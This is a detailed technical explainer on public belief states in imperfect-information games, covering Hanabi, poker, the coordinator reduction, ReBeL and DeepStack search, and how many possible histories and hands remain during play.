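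In one example game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize earns 10 points, and meeting the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen for a growl, at a loss of one point, and hears it from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. If both doors are equally likely at the start, one growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to only 85%, but two in a row raise it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%.

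In the version with two agents, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer indicates where the tiger is, and the probability is back at 85%. The first agent may hear a door creak, but creaks are only 90% reliable, so it also has to judge whether the second agent was confident enough to open a door. That depends on what the second agent had heard and what it believed about the first.

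When this reasoning goes on without end, no program can complete the belief update exactly in finite time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a version with a limited number of levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With M = 10 and l = 3, that is about a thousand. An agent with limited levels may also fail to predict an opponent who reasons at a higher level.

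The more sophisticated models in this approach assume that other agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, but real agents may do neither. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025 in several games, including a larger version of Kuhn poker. They trained simple statistical models to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the language models' internal activations. In long repeated games, the beliefs recovered this way drifted from what Bayes' rule prescribes. Across the games, acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved the language models' scores about 95% of the time.

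### How a public belief stops the regress

Foerster and colleagues avoid endless levels of beliefs about beliefs by using the public belief, which all players can calculate from the same public information. They all get the same answer, so each player can work out what any other player would believe with any given cards.

Suppose that Player 2 holds the queen in the first Kuhn poker example and Player 1 has just bet. Player 2 thinks that Player 1 has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4. If Player 1 has the king, Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is equally likely to have the jack or the queen, and if Player 1 has the jack, the queen or the king. Player 2 can work all of this out from the table of six deals, along with what Player 1 would expect a Player 2 with the jack to believe, and so on for every further level. Because one calculation gives the beliefs at every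 level, the public belief can also serve as the state of a new decision problem.

### When players know each other's policies

All of this assumes that the players' policies are common knowledge. If Player 2 thinks that Player 1 bluffs one time in three, while Player 1 thinks that Player 2 expects no bluffs, the two will calculate different public beliefs from the same bet.

The premise is reasonable for a team that trains together. Foerster and colleagues train their Hanabi players jointly and give them the same random seed, so that teammates can predict even each other's randomized choices. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that players need common knowledge of their strategies even for a simpler task, the binary consensus problem, in which they must all settle on the same one of two values.

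Players who have all agreed on a policy in advance can still lose this common knowledge during play. Lerer and colleagues start with such a policy, called a **blueprint policy**, and let players search for better moves during the game. This works if only one player searches, because that player knows that the rest are following the blueprint. If a second player also searches while assuming that the first followed the blueprint, the second player's beliefs will be wrong. Lerer and colleagues found that teams played poorly when their members searched independently in this way. In their solution, each player repeats the others' searches exactly, for every hand and past observation a teammate might have had. In two-player Hanabi, there can be almost ten million of these.

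The premise is harder to defend for strangers and opponents. Brown and colleagues adopt it for training, arguing that an opponent who plays repeatedly would eventually work out a player's policy. But learning a policy from play can be slow. Under the usual rules of Kuhn poker, as *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes them, neither player sees the other's card after a fold, so a player who folds to a bluff never learns that it was one. The opponent may also change policy in the meantime. In a single game against a stranger, a player has no earlier hands to learn from.

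## Why a public belief can serve as the state of the game

A chess player who sees the board can choose a move without knowing the earlier moves, apart from details such as the rule on repeated positions. A **state** is a summary of the past that is enough for deciding what to do next. A program can use states to work backwards, valuing the final positions first, then those one move earlier, and so on to the start.

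Hidden information breaks this method. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two teammates win if they choose the same side of a coin. The second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. If the first picks heads with probability p, the second should pick the likelier side, and they win with probability max(p, 1 − p). A program therefore can't calculate the value of even the last move without knowing the first player's policy. If that policy is public, this difficulty disappears, and the public belief can serve as the state of the game, as the position does in chess.

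### The coordinator argument

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed the argument for teams of controllers, such as those in a power grid or a sensor network, that share some of their data and keep the rest private. It works equally well for a team of card players:

1. The players have some information in common, and they never forget it. In two-player Hanabi, this includes every hint, play and discard.
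2. Imagine a coordinator who has only this common information. The coordinator can't see the hands, so instead of naming actions they give each player a **prescription**, a plan that says which action to take for each thing the player might privately know.
3. Each player looks up their own private information in the prescription and takes the action they find there. They make no other decisions.
4. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker and faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and everyone's private information. The coordinator's actions are prescriptions, and their observations are whatever becomes public next. Given the hidden state and the prescriptions, nothing earlier affects what happens next.
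5. In any POMDP, the decision-maker loses nothing by choosing on the basis of their current belief about the hidden state. The coordinator's belief is the public belief.
6. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every player has the common information and can work out what the coordinator would prescribe. Conversely, any set of policies can be turned into instructions from a coordinator. Once the public information is fixed, what remains of each policy is a prescription. The team's expected score is the same either way.

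A team can therefore play optimally even if each player considers only the public belief and their own private information. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) describes each player as carrying an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same prescriptions.

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with a one-step problem. Two players see the same public bit (a 0 or a 1), each also sees a private bit, and each chooses one of two actions. A player can face four combinations of bits, so each has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and a direct search compares 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. A coordinator who has seen the public bit only needs to give each player a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each value of the private bit. Each player has four possible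 prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can solve the problem separately for each value of the public bit, so it compares 32 pairs in total.

Improving one player's policy at a time while holding the others fixed would not give the same result. The process can stall at policies that no single player can improve, even though the team could do better by changing several at once. A player may also need to track a detail of the public history because a teammate's policy responds to it, even if the public belief makes that detail irrelevant to the best joint policy.

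The first premise matters because the belief update builds on all earlier public information and would fail if players could forget it. Garrido-Merchán keeps this condition in a 2026 restatement of the theorem. The theorem does not require much information to be public. If everything is public, a prescription is just an action, and the problem is an ordinary one for a single decision-maker. When no information is public, the coordinator learns nothing during play, and the prescriptions so far fully determine the belief at each step.

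### Why the next belief depends on the whole prescription

Foerster and colleagues call the coordinator's problem a **public belief Markov decision process**. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the decision-maker always knows the state. Here, the state is the public observation together with the public belief B, and the action is a prescription γ for the player whose turn it is. If f stands for the hidden cards and f_i for the part that this player can see, the expected reward is an average over the belief:

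r(B, γ) = Σ B(f) × r(f, γ(f_i))

When the player takes action u, everyone keeps the possibilities in which the prescription called for u and drops the rest:

B_new(f) = B(f) × 1[γ(f_i) = u] / Σ B(f′) × 1[γ(f′_i) = u]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the prescription maps that private information to u and 0 otherwise. It is the policy factor from the two-part update, for a deterministic policy. Any new public observation, such as a card turned face up, then changes the belief in the usual way.

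The new belief depends on what the player would have done with cards they don't hold, which Foerster and colleagues call "counterfactual actions". Their two-step game shows why. Each of two players receives one of two cards at random; call them X and Y. Player 1 looks at their own card and chooses action A, B or C. Player 2 sees that action and their own card, then also chooses A, B or C. The team's score depends on both cards and both actions. Suppose Player 1 chooses A:

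| Prescription if Player 1 has X | Prescription if Player 1 has Y | Public belief that Player 1 has X after seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 |
| A | A | 1/2 |
| C | A | 0 |

The first two prescriptions assign the same action to a player with X and lead to different beliefs only because they assign different actions to a player with Y.

The highest possible score is 10. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the team can guarantee this score only if neither player ever chooses B and Player 2's choice depends on Player 1's action. Player 1 must therefore choose A with one card and C with the other, so that the action reveals the card.

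Player 1 has 3² = 9 policies. Player 2 can face six combinations of card and observed action, so has 3⁶ = 729 policies. A direct search would compare 9 × 729 = 6,561 policy pairs. The coordinator can instead take each of Player 1's nine prescriptions in turn and choose Player 2's prescription separately for each action that might follow. Three of the nine can lead to only one action and the other six can lead to two, so there are (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) × 9 = 135 cases to check.

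Foerster and colleagues found that a program using exact public beliefs clearly outperformed a standard learning method on this game. The program improved little when it also learned directly from counterfactual actions, so most of the improvement came from the beliefs. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six very small games, with 32 runs of each method. A simple learning algorithm that used public beliefs solved all six games, while five methods that did not plan from public beliefs each solved between one and four, even after tuning.

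### The price of a single decision-maker

Even a game with six possible deals has infinitely many public belief states, because the probabilities can vary continuously. In team games, the expected score of any fixed plan is an average weighted by the belief, so it changes linearly as the belief changes. The value of a public belief state is the expected score of the best plan, so it is the maximum of these linear functions. Algorithms can use this structure to approximate the value at every belief from a limited number of beliefs.

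The number of prescriptions is a bigger obstacle. A player with m actions and k possible private observations has mᵏ prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán calculates how many there are at a single step:

| Players | Private observations per player | Actions | Prescriptions per player | Combinations for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

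If players take turns, the coordinator needs only one player's prescription at a time, but the number of possible prescriptions still grows exponentially. A reformulation is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because finding even a nearly optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues reduce storage by keeping a separate set of action probabilities for each private observation, instead of one probability for every prescription. Their program samples prescriptions from these probabilities and evaluates each one by its immediate reward and the beliefs it leads to. They tested it on a trading game in which two players each receive one of 12 items, make one announcement each from a choice of 12, and then privately request one of 144 possible trades. They score only if both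 requests match the items they hold. Players who don't coordinate succeed at most once in 144 games on average. The program found a perfect policy in 30 of 32 runs, and the five comparison methods never found one. But it can't handle a game as large as Hanabi, which Foerster and colleagues handled only by approximating the beliefs.

### Games with no fixed end

In a game that can go on forever, the private histories may grow without limit, and so may the beliefs and prescriptions that cover them. Nayyar and colleagues show that if each player's private memory has a fixed size and later rewards count for less, a team can play optimally using a rule that stays the same over time and is based on private information and the public belief. This result doesn't apply to players who remember every private observation.

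*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* handles this case by limiting players to the last ℓ steps of public and private information. The players may have different goals, so the solution is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium under this limit is also an approximate equilibrium of the full game if old information gradually stops mattering.

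In the paper's example, everyone sees noisy public signals about a changing hidden state. Let R be the largest reward at any step, let each step's rewards count δ times as much as those of the step before, and let α, a number below 1, measure how slowly old information loses its influence. The general bound then simplifies to 10Rα^ℓ/(1 − δ)^2, where ℓ is the window length, and no player can gain more than this by abandoning the policy. With R = 1, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, a window of 20 steps lowers the bound to about 0.001, but if each step can bring either of two public signals, there are more than a million possible windows of that length.

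Because the paper also assumes that the players' strategies don't affect the public belief, the theorem doesn't cover games like poker.

### Why a single position has no value in a zero-sum game

In a two-player **zero-sum** game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth two points if either player chose scissors and one point otherwise. Player 1 chooses first, but Player 2 doesn't see the choice. In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

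Suppose a program looks one move ahead for Player 1 and values each resulting history by assuming that Player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so the program can't derive the 40–40–20 mix from these values. If it always chose rock, Player 2 could learn to answer with paper, so the value of an action depends on how often Player 1 chooses it.

Player 2's information set has no fixed value either. It contains three histories, one for each choice Player 1 could have made, and its value depends on how likely each one is. If Player 1 chooses each a third of the time, Player 2 can average (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 of a point by choosing rock. If Player 1 chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, no reply averages more than zero.

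Adding the beliefs to the state solves this problem. Brown and colleagues illustrate the idea with a card game in which each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, a referee sees the cards, but the players don't. On their turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, and can therefore update the probabilities of both players' cards.

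The modified game has no private information. Its state consists of the public observations and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. Each move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. Such a public belief state has a unique value for each player, which is the average result if both play an equilibrium from there.

### Searching from public belief states

DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, used a neural network to estimate these values, so it could look a few moves ahead without searching to the end of the hand. Its developers trained the network on randomly generated public belief states. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones at random, since most of the examples would never come up in play. DeepStack needed poker-specific knowledge for this training to work.

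Their program, ReBeL, generates its training examples by playing against itself. It builds the part of the game that covers the next few moves from the current public belief state. It then improves both players' policies over many rounds of calculation, using the network to value the belief states where the search stops. The results for the starting belief state become training examples for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the later belief states and repeats the process. The network gives a separate value for each hand a player might hold, because the search depends on how well each hand does under the current policies.

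In games without hidden information, ReBeL works much like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi. ReBeL also beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Student of Games* (2021) also combines search with a network that takes public belief states as input, but it grows its search tree during the search instead of using a fixed depth. This lets the same algorithm play chess and Go as well as poker. The guarantees for both programs apply only to two-player zero-sum games.

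### When solving from a public belief is unsafe

The referee's game gives one player an advantage that the original game does not. In the rock-paper-scissors example, Player 1 has to announce their probabilities before Player 2 chooses. If Player 1 announces 40–40–20, every reply averages zero, so Player 2 loses nothing by always choosing scissors. In the referee's game, these two strategies form an equilibrium, because Player 1 can't change the announcement after hearing the reply. In the original game, Player 1 could switch to rock and win two points every time.

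A policy's **exploitability** is how much more it loses to the best possible opponent than an equilibrium policy would. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the public belief game can correspond to policies that are as exploitable as possible in the original game. They write that players who act later can "slack off". Teammates don't have this problem, because they have no reason to exploit each other.

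Garrido-Merchán states that an equilibrium of the public belief game always gives an equilibrium of the original game, but the rock-paper-scissors example contradicts this. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* proves that equilibria carry over to the original game, but for a different public game, in which players don't announce their probabilities.

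A lecture at MIT, MIT's *Public Belief States* (2024), lists three remedies: gadget games, ReBeL's method and regularisation.

**Gadget games.** When DeepStack recalculates its policy, it uses its own range, which it can work out from the policy it has followed, and a list of how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It doesn't rely on a belief about the opponent's hand, because that belief would be wrong if the opponent had played differently than expected. DeepStack looks for a policy that holds every opposing hand to its listed value or less, so the opponent can't gain from the recalculation, whatever mix of hands they have. Programs can enforce these limits with a gadget game, in which the opponent may either take the listed value at once or play on.

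The same method works in the rock-paper-scissors example, with Player 1's hidden choice in place of a hand. In equilibrium, each choice is worth zero to Player 1. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that Player 2 chooses rock, paper and scissors. Player 2 then needs to satisfy three conditions:

- If Player 1 chose rock, 2s − p ≤ 0.
- If Player 1 chose paper, r − 2s ≤ 0.
- If Player 1 chose scissors, 2p − 2r ≤ 0.

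Together they imply that 2s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ 2s, so r and p must both equal 2s, and the only possible policy is 40–40–20. Player 2 has recovered the safe policy without assuming anything about how often Player 1 makes each choice.

During play, ReBeL stops its calculation after a randomly chosen round and uses that round's policies and beliefs. The opponent can't tell which round it was, so they in effect face an average of the policies from all the rounds. With an accurate value network and enough rounds, this average is close to an equilibrium, even though the policy from a single round may be easy to exploit.

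Regularisation changes the players' goals slightly, for example by adding a small bonus for randomness. This can give every part of the game a unique equilibrium, so a later player no longer has a choice of equally good replies. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the public belief game then corresponds to one in the original game with the same bonus.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the bonus is 0.01 times the entropy of a player's policy, a standard measure of randomness. The equilibrium shifts to about 40.1% rock, 39.9% paper and 20% scissors. Against this mix, rock and paper each earn Player 2 about 0.0014 points on average, while scissors loses 0.0056. The bonus is also small, and it balances these differences only if Player 2 uses the same mix, so always choosing scissors is no longer a best reply. The resulting policy is only approximately an equilibrium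 of the game without the bonus, but a smaller bonus brings it as close as desired.

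## How many histories remain possible

DeepStack and ReBeL keep separate numbers for every hand a player might hold, which is practical in hold'em because each player has only two private cards. Larger hands, more players and unseen moves can produce far more possibilities than a computer can store. The number of possibilities also depends on whose information is used to count them, so published figures for different games are often not comparable.

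### Counting one Hanabi hand

A Hanabi card has one of five colours and one of five ranks, so there are 25 types of card. If each type could appear any number of times, there would be 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible five-card hands, counting different orders separately because hints point to particular cards.

Some of these hands are impossible, because they would need two red 5s, for example, or three red 2s. The deck has three copies of five types (the 1s), two copies of 15 types and one copy of five types (the 5s). Sorting the hands by their repeated cards gives the correct total:

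| Hand | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Five different types | 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 | 6,375,600 |
| One pair and three others | 20 × 2,024 × 60 | 2,428,800 |
| Two pairs and one other | 190 × 23 × 30 | 131,100 |
| Three of a kind and two others | 5 × 276 × 20 | 27,600 |
| Three of a kind and a pair | 5 × 19 × 10 | 950 |
| **Total** | | **8,964,050** |

In the second row, for example, 20 types have enough copies to form a pair, there are 2,024 ways to choose three types from the remaining 24, and the five cards can appear in 60 orders.

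This total is the number of hands that fit the public information at the start of a two-player game. A player also sees their teammate's hand, which rules out more hands: 8,935,500 remain possible if the teammate holds one 1 of each colour, but only 3,143,930 if the teammate holds all five 5s.

Counting ten cards by the same method gives about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, the figure that Foerster and colleagues report. This is less than the square of 8,964,050, which is about 8.0 × 10¹³, because both hands come from the same deck, so the players can't both have the red 5.

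If a history includes the order of the draw pile, there are far more possible histories, since the deck has about 1.2 × 10⁵⁶ distinguishable orders. But programs don't need to list them all. Players can't see the pile, so their actions don't depend on its order, and every order of the remaining cards stays equally likely.

### What one hint rules out

Suppose a player hears that their second and fourth cards are red. There are 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs of red types, but two red 5s are impossible, which leaves 24. The other three cards can't be red, so each has one of 20 types. Of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations, 7,756 are possible given the number of copies of each card: 6,840 with three different types, 912 with a pair and four with three of a kind. The hint leaves 24 × 7,756 = 186,144 hands, about 2% of the number possible before it.

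A hint that points to more cards usually rules out more hands. The table covers every possible number of red cards. Its last column adds up to the total above, which confirms the count.

| Red cards | Hands, if the positions are known | Possible sets of positions | Total hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,869,800 | 1 | 2,869,800 |
| 1 | 750,680 | 5 | 3,753,400 |
| 2 | 186,144 | 10 | 1,861,440 |
| 3 | 43,164 | 10 | 431,640 |
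| 4 | 9,200 | 5 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 1,770 | 1 | 1,770 |
| **All** | | | **8,964,050** |

Lerer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hint on the first turn cuts nearly ten million possibilities to 100,000.

Some of the remaining hands are more likely than others, because the deck has three copies of each 1 but only one of each 5. A hand with one 1 of each colour, in a given order, can arise in 3⁵ = 243 ways, while a hand with the five 5s in a given order can arise in only one, so the first hand is 243 times as likely.

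This also affects the player who has just heard about two red cards. If the player ignores the teammate's hand and reasons for giving the hint, the second card has a 30% chance of being a red 1 and a 10% chance of being the red 5. If the player also treated all 24 red pairs as equally likely, those chances would be 21% (5/24) and 17% (4/24).

### Larger hands and more players

Each extra card multiplies the number of possible Hanabi hands by about 24:

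| Cards in hand | Possible hands at the start |
|---|---|
| 4 | 371,460 |
| 5 | 8,964,050 |
| 6 | 214,120,100 |
| 7 | 5,059,643,050 |

Hanabi's published rules never give a player more than five cards, but researchers test their methods on larger hands. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) uses six-card and seven-card versions. *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) treats seven-card Hanabi as a game in which exact beliefs are infeasible to compute.

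The number of possible deals in poker grows in the same way. Two players with two cards each can receive about 1.6 million different deals. With four cards each, as in Omaha poker, there are about 53 billion. Solinas and colleagues point out that the number of deals grows only polynomially with deck size if hands stay at two cards, but exponentially with the number of cards in each hand.

Adding players to a game of Hanabi has opposite effects on the two kinds of count:

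| Players | Cards each | Possible hands for one player | Possible deals to all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8,964,050 | 6.2 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 5 | 8,964,050 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 4 | 371,460 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 4 | 371,460 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

In a five-player game, each player can see 16 of the 20 cards and has to work out only the other four. An onlooker can see none of the 20. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of five-player deals at more than 5 × 10²⁷. That is about five times the figure here, possibly because they count each choice of starting player separately.

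### How the sets grow and shrink during play

Hidden events add possibilities, and observations remove them. Suppose the player in the example above plays their second card, and it turns out to be a red 1. Before they draw a replacement, the other four cards can form 5 × 7,756 = 38,780 combinations. The replacement could be almost any card, so the draw raises the number of possible hands to 936,824, five times as many as before the play.

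Counting cards narrows the possibilities much further by the end of the game. When the draw pile runs out in a two-player game, each player can see every card except their own five, so they know which cards they hold but not the order. At most 5! = 120 hands remain possible, even without hints.

In hold'em, a player who sees only their own two cards must consider 1,225 possible hands for an opponent. That number falls to 1,081 after the first three shared cards are dealt and to 990 after all five.

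In trick-taking games such as bridge, each player in turn plays a card and must follow the suit of the first card if they can. A player who doesn't follow suit reveals that they have none of that suit left. Solinas and colleagues describe a position in which two players hold three unknown cards each. Of these six cards, three are from one suit, one is from a second and two are from a third. Without further information, there are 20 ways to divide them. But if Player 1 is known to have none of the third suit and Player 2 none of the second, only three divisions remain, because Player 2 must hold both cards of the third suit and one of the three cards of the first.

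In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. White has 20 possible first moves, and Black can't see any of them, so Black must consider 20 possible positions before replying. Further unseen moves multiply the possibilities, but seeing an opposing piece can eliminate most of them. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports that an information set can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves.

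### What the published figures count

Some published figures give the size of a player's information set, others give the size of the common-knowledge set or public state that contains it, and a few give something else, such as the number of hands in one player's range.

| Game | Number of possibilities | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em, before any shared cards | 1,326 | Hands in one player's range |
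| | 1,225 | Information set |
| | 1,624,350 | Public state, which is also the common-knowledge set |
| Two-player Hanabi, at the start | about 3 to 9 million | Information set, ignoring the draw pile |
| | 6.2 × 10¹³ | Public state, ignoring the draw pile |
| Oh Hell with 52 cards | over 10⁶¹ | Public state, including the order of dealing |
| Fog of War chess | often 10⁶, up to 10⁹ | Information set, in positions |
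| | up to 10¹⁸ | Common-knowledge set, in positions |
| Legends of Code and Magic, at the start of the battle | about 2¹⁰¹, or 2.5 × 10³⁰ | Information set |
| Stratego, at the start | 1.4 × 10³³ | Information set |

Oh Hell is a trick-taking game in which players bid on how many tricks they will win. The figure of 10⁶¹ comes from Solinas and colleagues, who count the same hands as different histories if the cards were dealt in a different order. If four players hold 12 cards each, there are about 3.4 × 10⁶⁶ ordered deals but only about 6.4 × 10³¹ different sets of hands.

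Their experiments also count deals that differ only in the order of the cards as separate histories. In one experiment, three players each receive three cards from a 12-card deck and play one trick. One more card lies face up to determine the trump suit, so eight cards are unseen, six of them in players' hands. Those six can be dealt in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways. Each player's played card could have been the first, second or third they received, which multiplies the total by 3³ = 27 and gives 544,320 possible histories. If the order of dealing is ignored, there are 2,520 possible sets of hands. After another trick, there are 12,960 histories but only 60 sets of hands.

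**Fog of War chess.** Zhang and Sandholm's largest figures come from a position in which all the pawns have advanced two squares and each player has been moving the other eight pieces around their first three rows, which contain 24 squares. The two bishops, one on a light square and one on a dark square, can be placed in 12 × 12 ways. The remaining six pieces can then be placed in 22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 / 4 ways, since the two knights are interchangeable and so are the two rooks. The product is about 1.9 × 10⁹ possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

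The common-knowledge set includes both players' arrangements, so it has about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. There are even more histories, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Such large information sets almost never occur in real games, where players try to find out what their opponent is doing. In a sample of 1,000 games played by Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, the average number of possible positions was 17,264.

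Common-knowledge sets can be broad after only two moves by each player. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions that look unrelated, one with both white knights developed and the other with Black's queen near White's king. A chain of nine links connects them, and each link joins two positions that one of the players can't tell apart.

**Legends of Code and Magic** is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which each player builds a 30-card deck. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) counts the hands and deck orders the opponent might have at the start of the battle. The number falls sharply as players use their cards.

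**Stratego.** Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the board. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues give more than 10³³ possible configurations. This matches the number of arrangements for one player, 40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!), where the denominator accounts for identical pieces. Their figure is therefore the size of an information set. The public state covers both players' arrangements and begins with about 2 × 10⁶⁶ possibilities.

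### Why the number alone does not determine the cost

A program may not need a separate entry for each history. In two-player Hanabi, each player's choices depend on the teammate's hand and public information. Lerer and colleagues explain that the public belief therefore splits into two lists of weights, one for each player's possible hands, and that the program can correct for the shared deck when it combines the lists. At the start of the game, the two lists have about 18 million entries in total, instead of 62 trillion for all pairs of hands.

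Hold'em has a similar structure. A program could find how often each hand would win when the players compare cards by checking all 1.6 million deals. It can instead sort the hands by strength and keep a running total of how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker one, correcting for cards that can't be in both hands. The work then depends mainly on the number of hands one player might hold.

Six-player hold'em has about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ possible deals, close to the size of the largest common-knowledge set that Zhang and Sandholm calculated for Fog of War chess. Yet Pluribus, a 2019 program, searched during play and beat professionals at this game. According to Zhang and Sandholm, this would not have been feasible without methods that exploit the structure of poker. They know of no comparable methods for Fog of War chess, where the computation that traditional methods need grows with the size of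 the whole common-knowledge set.

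## When possible histories can be listed, found or sampled

A program that cannot store every possible history may still be able to search, because some search methods need only a sample of histories to start. Solinas and colleagues distinguish five tasks for a program that knows the public state and the players' policies.

In the trick-taking position with only three possible divisions of six unseen cards, suppose the cards are the 7, 8 and 9 of hearts, one spade and two diamonds, and each player holds three. Player 1 is known to have no diamonds and Player 2 no spades, so Player 2 must hold both diamonds and one of the three hearts.

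| Task | What the program has to do | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Decide whether any history fits | Yes |
| Construction | Find one history that fits | Player 2 has the 7 of hearts |
| Generation | Draw a history at random, with the right probability | The 7, 8 or 9, with odds that depend on the policies |
| Counting | Work out how many histories fit | 3 |
| Enumeration | List them all | The 7, the 8 and the 9 |

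A program that can list every history and compute its reach probability can also do the other four tasks. Sampling a history also constructs one, and constructing one proves that one exists. During a real game, at least one possible history always exists, since some history must have produced the observations.

The best-known poker programs list the possible histories, whereas Student of Games generates them. It picks one of a player's action-observation histories according to that player's range, then draws a full history from the belief associated with that action-observation history.

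Solinas and colleagues call a method efficient if the number of steps grows at most polynomially with t, the length of the observation sequence, for example like t² or t³ rather than 2ᵗ. Checking a proposed history is efficient, but finding one to check can be much harder. To check a history, the program replays it, compares each public observation with what the players saw, and checks that the policies give every action a probability above zero.

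### A game in which finding one history is hard

The Boolean satisfiability problem is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause is a condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Nobody knows an algorithm that always solves this problem in polynomial time, even if each clause has only three parts. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP, which means that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most complexity theorists believe that P = NP is false.

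Solinas and colleagues turn the problem into a game. Player 1 secretly assigns true or false to each of m variables, and after that no player has any real choices. At each step, the game publicly reveals a random three-part clause that Player 1's values satisfy. The histories that fit the public state are therefore the assignments that satisfy every clause revealed so far.

With three variables, there are eight possible sets of values. The clause "A, B or C is true" rules out the one in which all three are false, and every other clause that uses all three variables also rules out exactly one. A program can easily keep track of which sets remain. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets of values, far too many to go through.

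Any list of clauses that has a solution can come up in this game. A program that could quickly construct a history for every public state could therefore solve satisfiability problems too. Given the clauses as public observations, it would construct a history in which Player 1's first move is a solution. If it found no history within its time limit, the list would have no solution. Player 1 chooses values uniformly at random, so its policy doesn't rule any out.

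Solinas and colleagues conclude that construction in this game is FNP-complete, so it is as hard as any search problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Generation and enumeration are at least as hard, because both produce a history that fits. This is a worst-case result. Many lists of clauses are easy to satisfy, and the proof does not show how often hard ones would come up in play.

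### What has to grow for the problem to be hard

The forward algorithm, a standard statistical method for tracking a hidden state, seems at first to contradict this result. It keeps one probability for each possible state. At each step, it updates these probabilities using the chances of moving between states, then reweights them by how well each state fits the new observation. With W states, this takes about W² operations per step, however long the game has lasted. The satisfiability game is even easier to track, because the state never changes after Player 1's move. The program only has to cross out the values that conflict with each new clause.

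With 20 variables, there are 1,048,576 sets of values, which a computer can easily go through. Only 9,120 different clauses can be made with three different variables each, so a long enough game must repeat some. For any fixed number of variables, the game therefore becomes easy as it gets longer.

The difficulty comes from letting the number of variables grow. In their proof, Solinas and colleagues convert a list of clauses with m variables into a game with m variables and more than 2ᵐ world states. They define the five tasks for a single game with a fixed set of states, but their theorem is about a family of games, one for each m. The same kind of growth affects belief tracking in general. Bonet and Geffner (2019) point out in *Factored Probabilistic Belief Tracking* that the ordinary update takes time exponential in the number of variables that describe the state.

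The number of histories can also grow while the number of world states stays the same. If someone flips a coin out of sight at every step, there are only two states, heads and tails, but 2ᵗ histories after t flips. The forward algorithm avoids this growth by merging all histories that end in the same state. In a game, it can't always merge them, because players' actions also depend on what they remember.

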